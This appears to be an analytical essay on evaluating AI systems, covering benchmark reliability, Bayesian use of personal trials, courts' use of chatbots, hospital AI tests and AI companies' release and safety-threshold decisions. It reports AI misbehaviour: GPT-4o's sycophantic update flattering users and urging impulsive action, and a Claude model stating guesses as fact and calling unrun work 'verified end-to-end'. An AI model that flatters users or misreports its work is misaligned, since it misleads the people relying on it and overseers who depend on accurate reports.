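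Anthropic replied that some of Claude's election safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a voter at home doesn't use the developer interface. The non-profit's reply addresses it the right way, by putting the same questions to both the interface and the website, but the strength of that comparison depends on the number of questions. With 50 on the website and a third of the answers wrong, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, so the website could be considerably more accurate and still be called "comparable". But if its error rate was anywhere near one in three, it was still too high for people who need to know where to vote. The developer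 interface is also the right thing to test for a company that plans to build its own election service on Claude.

### What benchmarks still do better

Researchers found most of these faults because benchmarks are open to inspection. OpenAI could examine SWE-bench Verified's tests because they are public. METR could give maintainers the code from Epoch AI's earlier model runs instead of running the models itself. Other people can recheck an accountant's informal trial of a chatbot only if the accountant kept the questions and answers.

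Benchmarks also have far more tasks than personal trials. Epoch AI uses 484 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which gives a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way for a model that scores 80%. With ten tasks, it would be about 25 points. Repeating the same tasks on a later model shows whether the score has changed, and running them on several models in the same setup gives a better comparison than one person's impressions can. Many benchmark errors also affect every model similarly. A wrong answer key may lower two models' scores by the same amount and leave their order intact.

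Comparing models by benchmark scores is less reliable when a flaw in the benchmark affects one model more than another, as contamination can. In METR's review, GPT-5's code was noticeably worse in quality than the Claude models' code, but the automatic tests did not measure quality. Benchmarks are therefore most useful for shortlisting systems, which a professional can then compare on real work.

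### Turning a score into trials

A tester who has a benchmark score and a few trials of their own can combine them into one estimate. Suppose a model scores 90% on a 500-task benchmark that resembles the tester's work, then succeeds in six of ten tasks drawn at random from that work. Ten trials are too few to justify ignoring the benchmark. But the tester shouldn't simply add them to the benchmark results, because a large benchmark gives a precise success rate for its own tasks without showing how well that rate transfers to the tester's work.

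The tester can instead count the score as a much smaller number of their own trials, as a Bayesian learner does with knowledge of similar tools. If the tester decides that it is worth 20, a score of 90% counts as 18 successes and two failures. Statisticians write this starting belief as a beta distribution, Beta(18, 2). In general, Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and the tester updates it by adding new successes to a and new failures to b:

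Beta(18 + 6, 2 + 4) = Beta(24, 6)

The mean is 24/30, or 80%. On these assumptions, the success rate on the tester's own work has a 95% probability of being between 64% and 92%, and about a 6% probability of being above the benchmark's 90%.

The combination also limits how much an unlucky or lucky start can distort the estimate. If the model had failed its first task, the estimate would have dropped from 90% to 86%, which is no reason to abandon the model. Ten successes out of ten would have raised the estimate to 93%, not 100%.

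### Choosing the discount

Nothing in the data makes the benchmark worth exactly 20 trials. That number is the tester's judgement about how far success rates at work tend to fall from benchmark scores. For a benchmark score m worth n trials, the standard deviation of the starting belief is

√(m(1 − m)/(n + 1))

With m at 90% and n at 20, this is about 6.5 percentage points. A tester who sets n at 20 therefore expects the rate at work to differ from the score by about that much. Someone who expects larger differences should give the benchmark less weight, which can change the estimate a good deal.

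| Weight of the 90% score | Expected difference from the score | Estimate after six successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 trials | 15 points | 67% |
| 8 trials | 10 points | 73% |
| 20 trials | 6.5 points | 80% |
| 50 trials | 4.2 points | 85% |
| 500 trials | 1.3 points | 89% |

Counting all 500 tasks at full weight would make the tester's own trials almost irrelevant. It would also assume that the two rates agree to within a point or two, which is hard to believe after METR's review. If an office would make different decisions at 67% and 85%, it should run more trials before deciding. The choice of weight matters much less with 60 successes in 100 trials, where a weight of 3 gives 61% and a weight of 50 gives 70%.

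When a benchmark is known to err in one direction, adjusting its score is better than giving it less weight. A software team whose code has to satisfy strict maintainers might subtract METR's 24 points from the 90% benchmark score and start from 66%. If the team still gives that figure the weight of 20 trials, its starting belief is Beta(13.2, 6.8), and six successes in ten trials bring the estimate to 64%. The 24 points come from older models on three open-source projects, so how much to subtract is also a judgement.

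The tester should also check how surprising the trial results are. Under Beta(18, 2), a model would succeed in six or fewer of ten tasks only about 4% of the time. Such a result may be bad luck, but the benchmark may also have deserved less weight, or something may have gone wrong in the setup. If all four failures involved scanned documents and the benchmark contained none, averaging them with the other tasks would hide the most useful result. The tester should keep a separate estimate for scanned documents and give the benchmark little or no weight in it.

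If one benchmark counts as 20 trials, a second with the same 90% score doesn't automatically bring the total to 40. Both may share a weakness, such as using only self-contained tasks, and then the second adds little information. When a new version of the model arrives, the tester can start again from its benchmark score, adjusted for what the old trials revealed about the benchmark. If the old version scored 90% but succeeded in only 60 of 100 office tasks, the new version's score of 95% is a poor starting estimate unless the tester first subtracts much of that 30-point gap.

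## How personal trials affect adoption

A system that gets 80% of answers right can be worth using for one job and not for another, depending on how much a correct answer saves and how much harm an error does.

### The break-even point

Suppose a correct answer saves 20 minutes and an error that nobody notices costs three hours. If the system succeeds at a rate r, the average gain per task in minutes is

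20r − 180(1 − r)

This is zero when r is 90%, so using the system is worthwhile only above that rate. The 90% figure is Vafa and colleagues' threshold, α/(1 + α), with α = 9 because one error cancels out nine correct answers.

Ten trials without a failure show only that the success rate is above about 74%, and at 74% the office would lose 32 minutes on every task. Raising that lower bound to 90% takes 29 trials without a failure.

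The 95% bound is cautious, and an office that can tolerate a mistake may prefer its best estimate. If it assumes before the trials that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, ten successes in ten trials give an estimate of 11/12, or about 92%. The expected gain is then just over three minutes per task, a thin margin that depends on a starting assumption few people would hold.

The office can also check each answer before using it. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that a person who catches an error then does the task by hand as before.

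| Success rate | Gain per task without checking | Gain per task with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | −32 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| 90% | 0 minutes | 9.4 minutes |
| 95% | 10 minutes | 12.2 minutes |
| 99% | 18 minutes | 14.4 minutes |

Using an AI and checking its work is worthwhile if it succeeds more than about 73% of the time, and ten trials without a failure are just enough to justify that. Using it without checks is worthwhile only above about 96.5%, which would take 85 trials without a failure to establish, so someone who stops checking after ten has far too little evidence.

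### Disuse and misuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who studied how people work with automated systems such as those in aircraft, distinguished disuse, which is neglecting or underusing automation, from misuse, which is relying on it too much. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) defined disuse as rejecting a tool that would bring a net gain, and misuse as relying on one that wouldn't. In the example above, refusing a 95% system is disuse, and using an 80% system without checking is misuse.

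According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse because designers often forget how rare the real problem is. Suppose an AI system looks for dangerous clauses in contracts, and 10 clauses in 1,000 are dangerous. If it flags 95% of the dangerous clauses and 5% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 59 flags, about 49 of them false. A lawyer who tries it for a day may well switch it off. But if each flag takes five minutes to read, the lawyer would find nine or ten dangerous clauses in about five hours, which could be worth the time.

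Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three-quarters of a second. A computer aid also gave answers. In one set of experiments, students saw the aid's answer only after committing to their own. They then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten random photographs. Of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% still chose their own.

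When the aid gave its opinion first, students erred 27% of the time if the aid was wrong and 13% of the time if it was right. The researchers interpreted this as more misuse than disuse. That interpretation is doubtful, because someone who followed the aid blindly would have erred 100% and 0% of the time, and someone who ignored it would have erred at roughly equal rates. The students seem to have given the aid's opinion only modest weight. The payment experiment is better evidence, and it resembles a spot-check in which an expert works out the answer before looking at the AI's. But the students were judging a simple contrast detector 25 years ago.

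Disuse is harder to discover than misuse because people who have rejected a tool stop seeing its results. Misuse can also follow from a sound trial. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, some participants gave the AI every problem after it had done well on the hard ones.

Surveys can't easily measure how common either mistake is. If a doctor reports giving up a tool because it was unreliable, that could be disuse or a sensible decision, and researchers can't tell which from the answer alone. Reports from satisfied users, such as those in METR's 2026 survey, have the same weakness.

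### A judge tries ChatGPT

Judges have described their spot-checks in unusual detail because they publish their reasoning. In May 2024, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, and the parties disagreed over whether this was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. American judges often settle such questions by asking what ordinary people would take a word to mean.

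Judge Kevin Newsom wrote a separate opinion about his attempt to decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. He had not found the answer in dictionaries, and photographs of the trampoline didn't look much like landscaping to him, though he couldn't say why. A clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The reply covered changes to land for "aesthetic or practical purposes", including paths and fences, which matched Newsom's own impression. When it was asked directly about the trampoline, ChatGPT's answer was that installing one could be landscaping. Google's Bard gave a less definite answer.

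Newsom at first thought it "positively absurd" to ask a chatbot what a word means, but he ended at "a pretty firm 'maybe'". The court didn't need the answer, because Snell had said in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment.

This was a small trial without an answer key, so Newsom could judge the definition only by whether it sounded right to him. He warned himself against accepting it on that basis.

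### Thirty answers about "physically restrained"

Newsom ran a larger trial for *United States v. Deleon*, which the Eleventh Circuit decided in September 2024. Joseph Deleon had robbed a shop by pointing a gun at the cashier, apparently without touching him. The sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone. Newsom asked ChatGPT and Claude what the phrase ordinarily means. When he asked Claude the same question again, he got a slightly different answer, which worried him.

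He therefore asked the free versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the question ten times each, in a new chat each time. He found that the wording varied but the answers shared a "common core" of physical contact or a physical device. He reported that GPT-4o and Claude mentioned physical force, means or barriers every time, and all 20 of their replies in his appendix do.

Newsom's test of the chatbots did not change the sentence, because earlier rulings required the court to count the threat with the gun as physical restraint. He accepted that those rulings were binding but thought they were wrong, and the chatbots' definitions were consistent with his view. He concluded that language models could play a "valuable auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries.

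Newsom came to see the variation as a point in the models' favour. He argued that if he could ask every speaker of American English, their answers would also differ in wording around a common core. But survey answers vary because different people give them, while ten answers from one chatbot vary because the software picks words partly at random. Repeating the question tests how consistently that chatbot defines the phrase, not whether the public would agree, and a chatbot with a mistaken definition could repeat it ten times. Using three models helps a little, although they were probably trained on much of the same text.

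### Criticism of the judge's method

Critics writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, objected more broadly that if the same question gets different answers over time, the answers are "matters of subjective opinion, not empirical fact". That goes too far, because a survey can also vary from sample to sample and still measure something. In another post, they made the stronger point that *Snell* gives no clear basis for its claim that language models map how people use words. They prefer corpus linguistics, in which researchers study large collections of real text using published methods that others can repeat.

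*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that Newsom's queries assume one correct meaning, and notes that a model may give an unqualified yes to one prompt about the trampoline and the opposite answer to another. A judge who sees only one of those replies would not know that the question was close.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested how well models match ordinary readers. They used 138 short stories about insurance claims, for which an earlier study had collected the opinions of 1,338 native English speakers in the United States. In one story, a driver insured for car accessories damages a navigation device. The researchers gave each story to GPT-4 and 14 models with downloadable weights, and worded the question in nine ways. Some changes were as small as asking for "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or swapping two options.

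Changes in wording could reverse a model's conclusion. Agreement with the human readers was moderate at best, and for some models it appeared only with certain wordings. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a lawsuit could choose the wording that favours its case.

The study doesn't directly test what Newsom did in *Deleon*. He asked for a definition, while the researchers asked whether a policy covered a loss, which is closer to his trampoline question. They also took each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word. A chatbot that can explain its answer might do better, and newer models may be more consistent. Still, the study shows two checks that Newsom did not make in either trial, varying the wording and comparing the answers with those of real people.

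### One sum on three computers

A month after *Deleon*, a court in Saratoga County, New York, also saw a chatbot's answers vary but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Matter of Weber*, a ruling published on the New York courts' website, an expert witness had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his estimate of a trust's losses but couldn't remember what he had asked it.

Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. Copilot answered $949,070.97, but gave $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000 when asked the same question on two other court computers. Schopf accepted that the differences were small but wrote that their existence "calls into question the reliability and accuracy of Copilot".

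The three answers are within about 0.3% of one another. Schopf still had better reason than Newsom to object to variation, because the calculation has one right answer and at least two of the three must be wrong. But he did not compare them with a figure calculated from the fund's published returns. The answers imply growth of about 8.6% a year, and if that rate is wrong, all three are badly wrong even though they agree closely. If it is right, Copilot's answers were accurate enough to reveal a large error in the expert's arithmetic, but not to replace the calculation.

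Schopf had already rejected the expert's estimate for other reasons, including that it used the wrong time period and lacked a full analysis. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that the evidence should go through a Frye hearing, in which a court decides whether experts in the field generally accept a method. This rule is sensible whatever one thinks of the three-computer test, because the expert could not repeat his query or explain how Copilot had reached its answer.

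### Later use by courts

Other judges have followed Newsom's example. *Ross v. United States* (2025), a District of Columbia Court of Appeals case, concerned a woman prosecuted after leaving a dog in a hot car. The National Law Review reports that both the majority and the dissent used ChatGPT. Judge Joshua Deahl, who dissented, asked it whether 80 minutes in 98-degree heat (37°C) would create a strong likelihood of harm to the dog beyond a reasonable doubt, and its answer was yes. It gave a more guarded answer to a comparison question about whether a car in an earlier case was worth more than $1,000.

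The comparison was a useful precaution because it showed that ChatGPT didn't agree to everything. But a question that contains the legal standard can lead the model to repeat it, and *Prompting from the bench* gives good reason to try other wordings before relying on the reply.

Scher (2026) writes in the *Southern California Law Review* that language models increasingly help judges interpret laws and contracts. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, in *Colorado Lawyer*, calls the models useful but subject to error and bias, and treats their place in legal analysis as an open question.

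### False citations

Misuse is easier to see when lawyers file court papers that cite invented cases. Advocate's *AI in the courts* describes the first such incident to make national news, in which a court fined the lawyers $5,000. The article's author admits having wrongly expected other lawyers to learn from it. Penalties have since risen as courts try to stop the practice, though in January 2025 a federal court in California fined a criminal defence lawyer only $1,500.

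These fines don't show how the lawyers came to trust a chatbot. A good trial may have led some of them to misuse it, for example if they checked 20 citations, found them all real and stopped checking. Others may never have checked any.

Even a very good trial wouldn't justify skipping the check. Suppose checking one citation takes five minutes of a lawyer's time, worth $25, and a false one leads to a $5,000 fine. Checking saves money on average if more than 0.5% of citations are false (25/5,000). After 20 real citations in a row, the 95% upper bound on the rate of false ones is still 14%, and it takes 598 in a row to lower the bound to 0.5%. The true threshold is below 0.5%, because a false citation can also harm the client.

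### A hospital tests five tools

An organisation can run a more careful trial than one person can and still struggle to interpret the results. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 observing the radiology department of a large American hospital. They followed 23 managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, as they considered five AI tools for reading medical images. One tool came from a vendor and the others from research groups or open-source projects.

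The developers' figures looked excellent. For four of the tools, the managers relied on a measure called AUC. For a tool that detects disease, this is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect tool has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For the brain tumour tool, they used a similar measure of how closely its outlines matched those drawn by experts.

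| Tool | Developers' accuracy figure | Hospital's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a child's bone age | 0.989 | Continue |
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91 | Continue |
| Putting urgent chest X-rays first | 0.85 to 0.97 | Continue |
| Finding cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Unclear |
| Classifying lumps on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Unclear |

All five disappointed the managers when the hospital tried them on its own cases. One manager called the brain tumour outlines "atrocious" because they included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

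While looking for the cause, the managers began to doubt the answer keys. Most keys were radiologists' opinions, and radiologists often disagree. To estimate bone age, they compare a child's hand X-ray with pictures in an atlas, but hospitals use different atlases. When the managers projected one of their own brain tumour keys, they couldn't agree on whether it was right.

They also noticed how much information the keys and the tools left out. Radiologists normally compare a new mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and failing to is malpractice. The experts in the mammogram study saw only the current image, so that they and the AI would have the same information. This may have exaggerated the tool's lead of 0.11 over radiologists. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and did not use the patient's history.

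An unreliable answer key can make a good tool look worse than it is. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10% to 20% of cases. Suppose a tool chooses between "cancer" and "no cancer" and is right 90% of the time, while the radiologist who supplies the answer key is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right (76.5%) or both are wrong (1.5%), so the tool appears to be right only 78% of the time. A tool that has learned to make the same mistakes as the radiologist would score higher.

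The hospital's own trials therefore weren't clearly better than the developers' tests. They used the right patients, but sometimes judged the tools against a less reliable standard. The mammogram tool's developers had checked its results against biopsies, while the hospital relied on one radiologist's opinion for most cases. Determining reliably whether those patients had cancer would have required biopsies or at least a year of follow-up.

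Three of the tools went forward despite their poor results, for reasons that fit the break-even calculation. The managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it. The chest tool only changed the order in which doctors read X-rays, so a false alarm did little harm. The ultrasound tool, by contrast, slowed doctors down by making them draw two boxes around each lump.

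Lebovitz and colleagues studied one hospital, and its image-reading tools were much older than today's models, but their practical advice applies to any benchmark graded by experts. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina tell managers to look past performance reports and find out what the developers treated as the truth.

### Daily use or formal tests

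Software teams face a similar choice when they build products on language models. Since 2025 they have publicly debated whether a product needs formal tests, usually called evals, or whether developers can judge it by using it every day.

Daily use works best when the developers are also typical customers, as they may be for a coding tool. If 50 developers each make 20 requests a day, the team sees 1,000 real tasks, and a fault that affects 1% of them will appear about ten times a day. The developers also notice faults that nobody thought to test for, such as answers that are correct but tiring to read. Formal tests take time to write and can reward the wrong thing, as METR found when maintainers reviewed code that had passed a benchmark's tests.

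The case for formal tests is strongest when a product gets slightly worse. Suppose an update lowers the success rate from 95% to 92%. A developer who makes 20 requests a day will see an average of 1.6 failures a day instead of 1, which is easy to mistake for bad luck. A team would need roughly 1,000 tasks on each version to detect the change reliably, or fewer if it ran the same tasks on both. Daily use may produce that many tasks, but nobody can compare the versions without a record of successes and failures. Developers also learn to avoid requests that the product handles badly, so it can seem to improve when only their habits have changed.

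Even experts can form wrong impressions from daily use, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed. Developers of a product that gives tax or medical advice may not recognise a bad answer. A team building a coding tool can reasonably start with daily use and turn each failure it finds into a test, but a team building a tax product needs accountants to grade a fixed set of cases before customers rely on it.

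## Expert impressions and tests in safety decisions and human review

AI companies face the same choice between impressions from daily use and formal tests when they decide whether to release a model. The stakes are higher for them because a mistake can reach hundreds of millions of people within days.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

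OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. It ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users. Experienced model designers talked to the model in what staff call "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of ChatGPT users tried the update while OpenAI recorded their ratings, preferences between versions and usage.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the users liked it. Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that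 night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

None of the tests that OpenAI used for launch decisions specifically measured sycophancy. The user trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The training may have had the same weakness, because the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to give more weight to spot-checks and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good.

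The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks. That is a fair description of this launch, but one launch is not enough evidence that impressions are usually better than tests. OpenAI did not report how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out fine, and companies have little reason to write about those cases.

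Suppose 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers doubt 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would doubt 40 faulty ones and 285 sound ones, so only 12% of the doubted updates would be faulty. Delaying every doubted update would still make sense if releasing a faulty one did more than about seven times as much harm as delaying a sound one. If testers doubted only 5% of the sound updates, 46% of the doubted updates would be faulty. A company can find out which case applies by recording each tester's verdict before launch and later comparing it with what happened.

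Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, calls it risky to rely on qualitative judgements, because odd models are common and testers can convince themselves that a model is good or bad. Testers can also use their doubts to design a better test. In April 2025, the testers could have collected the answers that bothered them and asked colleagues to compare them blind with the old version's answers.

### Surveys of Anthropic's own staff

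Anthropic has used staff impressions to judge whether its models could replace its researchers. Its safety policy calls for stronger precautions if they can, because AI that does AI research could speed up progress so much that the company can no longer assess the risks properly. In late 2025, the threshold was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher".

Benchmarks used to be enough to show that a model couldn't do a researcher's job, because models failed even short research tasks. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on one set of such tasks, just above the limit of 0.6 that Anthropic had set. Passing short tasks doesn't show that a model can do the whole job, so Anthropic also asked its staff. The table gives the results from three system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models.

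| Model and date | Staff surveyed | Question | First answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent | Could it completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | None thought so |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of roles | Was it more than 50% likely that, with three months of better tooling, it could replace an entry-level researcher? | 2 said it already could, 3 said likely, 11 said unlikely |
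| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, now or after three months of better tooling? | 1 said it already could, 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months |

Each of the 18 participants spent more than two hours trying Opus 4.5 on their own work. Anthropic had decided in advance to rule out that the model had reached the threshold if fewer than half of them thought it could automate the job and their median estimate of the productivity gain was less than threefold. Eight participants could therefore have answered yes and Anthropic could still have ruled it out.

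For Opus 4.6, Anthropic contacted the five people who had given positive answers. It reported that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it summarised the result as 0 of 16. Anthropic had some reason to ask, because several of the five had given inconsistent answers, such as also doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. But some of the other 11 may have misread the question too. Rechecking only the positive answers can only lower the total, just as rerunning only GPT-3's failures could only raise its score.

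Anthropic did not follow up with respondents after the Mythos Preview survey, although it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers again. The first answers in the two surveys were almost the same, at 5 of 16 (31%) and 5 of 18 (28%). The apparent rise from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18 therefore arises because only the first survey had a follow-up, and it is little evidence about the models. Both samples are also small, and 5 of 16 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 11% to 59% among similar staff.

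### Criticism of the surveys

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined the Opus 4.6 survey in detail. The lowest answer staff could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that replacement was unlikely, though few people would call a 40% chance a low risk. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

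METR also thought the wording could bias answers downwards. Staff read in the survey's opening line that it was a main input in ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR found no sign of strong pressure in the follow-up conversations, but it had seen only summaries of them. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it, so "0 of 16" was not quite accurate.

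The respondents also have a stake in the result. Their employer earns money from releasing models, and a positive answer would mean extra precautions and more work. People may also be reluctant to conclude that a model can do their job, but staff who are proud of a model may overrate it. None of the surveys measured how large these effects were, but a company could reduce them by having an outside group run the survey and keep the answers anonymous.

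METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its survey gave little support for it.

Anthropic's productivity surveys have the same problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in March 2026 the company asked 130 staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, and the median answer was about four times as much. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains from AI. If its staff overestimated by the same proportion as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial, the true figure would be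 about 2.7 times, though nobody knows whether that error carries over to newer models and different people.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people had spent answering it, because a real fourfold gain would be a radical change. Anthropic argued that its overall progress had still sped up by less than two times, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It added that the major discoveries first credited to Mythos Preview had turned out, on investigation, to be real but smaller than people had thought. Staff impressions can therefore overrate a model too, at least when people are excited about a success.

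### From surveys to daily use

By April 2026, Anthropic had stopped treating the survey as its main evidence. It decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly because staff had used it extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and watching their work. Anthropic admitted that the basis for such a judgement is hard to show to outsiders.

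The system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, made the evidence easier to check. Anthropic sampled 886 everyday uses of the model and had Claude look for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41 of the uses (4.6%), the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 (1.8%) it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case it called a revised report workflow "verified end-to-end" without running it, and the workflow failed as soon as the user tried it.

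These figures are more useful than a survey answer because they have a denominator, and comparing them with a later model's figures could show whether that model makes such mistakes less often. They may be too low, since Claude could have missed some mistakes. The sample also includes only tasks that staff chose to give the model, so it leaves out work they expected it to do badly.

The question also changed. For Mythos 5, the threshold was whether the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether AI was dramatically speeding up progress. A model could do every junior researcher's job and still fall short of the first condition, so a "no" in June 2026 is much less reassuring than one in November 2025.

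In September 2026, Anthropic did not run the old automated research tasks on Claude Mythos 5.1 because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It had already built another test from its own history, in which the model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Tests like this can replace saturated ones, but only for work that has a known answer.

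METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model, was unlikely to fully automate AI research, but it was unsure. It based its view of the model's progress mainly on one test, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic, so this outside assessment also relied partly on insiders' impressions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", though he thinks most of the decisions are good. He disagreed with Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the research threshold, which is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. That estimate is too uncertain to show whether the speedup has reached the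 threshold.

### Expert impressions of biological risk

Companies also ask biologists to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. One biosecurity expert questioned Opus 4.5 over two days and reported that, unlike earlier models, it had produced some creative ideas that seemed credible. Anthropic treated this as an early warning and planned more tests.

Experts can find faults that automated tests miss. Those who examined Mythos 5.1 found that it almost never invented citations but occasionally misrepresented the conclusions of real papers, an error that only someone who knows the field is likely to notice. Anthropic called its automated biology tests necessary but not sufficient and weighed them together with the experts' reports.

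Experts' estimates of how much a model helped them are weaker evidence. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Like METR's programmers, they had to imagine working without it.

A randomised trial can make that comparison directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their biological safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff graded the results without knowing who had used AI.

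Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before the trial, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected 27% and 12%. They greatly overestimated what novices could do, with or without AI.

The trial can't rule out that AI helped, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' ratio of 2.25. People with AI did better on growing cells (69% against 55%), though this could also be chance, and they tended to get further through the steps of each task. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated improvement was about 1.4 times,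 with a range that also includes no effect.

Over the eight weeks, participants using AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may struggle to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question, and that video may teach hand skills better than text.

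The trial measured whether novices could carry out known procedures, while Anthropic's experts were judging whether newer models could help skilled people develop novel weapons, so the trial can't prove the experts wrong. By the time its results appeared in February 2026, better models had replaced the ones it tested. An expert can examine a new model in two days, whereas a trial like this will often finish after companies have had to decide. Companies can still use past trials to check how accurate their experts' predictions were.

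### Sampling AI output for human review

After an AI system is released, organisations often rely on people to check its output. Suppose an insurer's AI writes 10,000 letters a month, and each has a 0.5% chance of containing a particular fault. A reviewer who reads 200 random letters and recognises the fault every time it appears still has a 37% chance of finding none (0.995²⁰⁰). If the reviewer recognises it only half the time, that chance rises to 61%.

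Of the usual methods, only random sampling gives a fair estimate of the overall fault rate without further adjustment. It may also find problems that nobody expected. But the reviewer spends most of their time on letters where a fault is unlikely or would do little harm.

With risk-weighted sampling, the reviewer reads more of the letters that are most likely to be wrong or would do most harm. Suppose 1,000 of the letters reject claims and have a 4% fault rate, while the other 9,000 have a rate of 0.1%. If the reviewer reads 150 rejections and 50 other letters, the chance of missing the problem falls from 37% to about 0.2%. This improvement depends on the insurer correctly identifying where the risk is. If the faults were all in the other 9,000 letters, at a rate of about 0.56%, the reviewer would have a 76% chance of finding none of them in the 50 read from that group.

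The results then need weighting, as they do for a test that mixes routine and hard tasks. If six of the 150 rejections are faulty and none of the other 50 letters are, the raw fault rate is 3% but the weighted rate is 0.4%. The weighted rate is still uncertain, because finding no faults in 50 letters is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 6% in the larger group.

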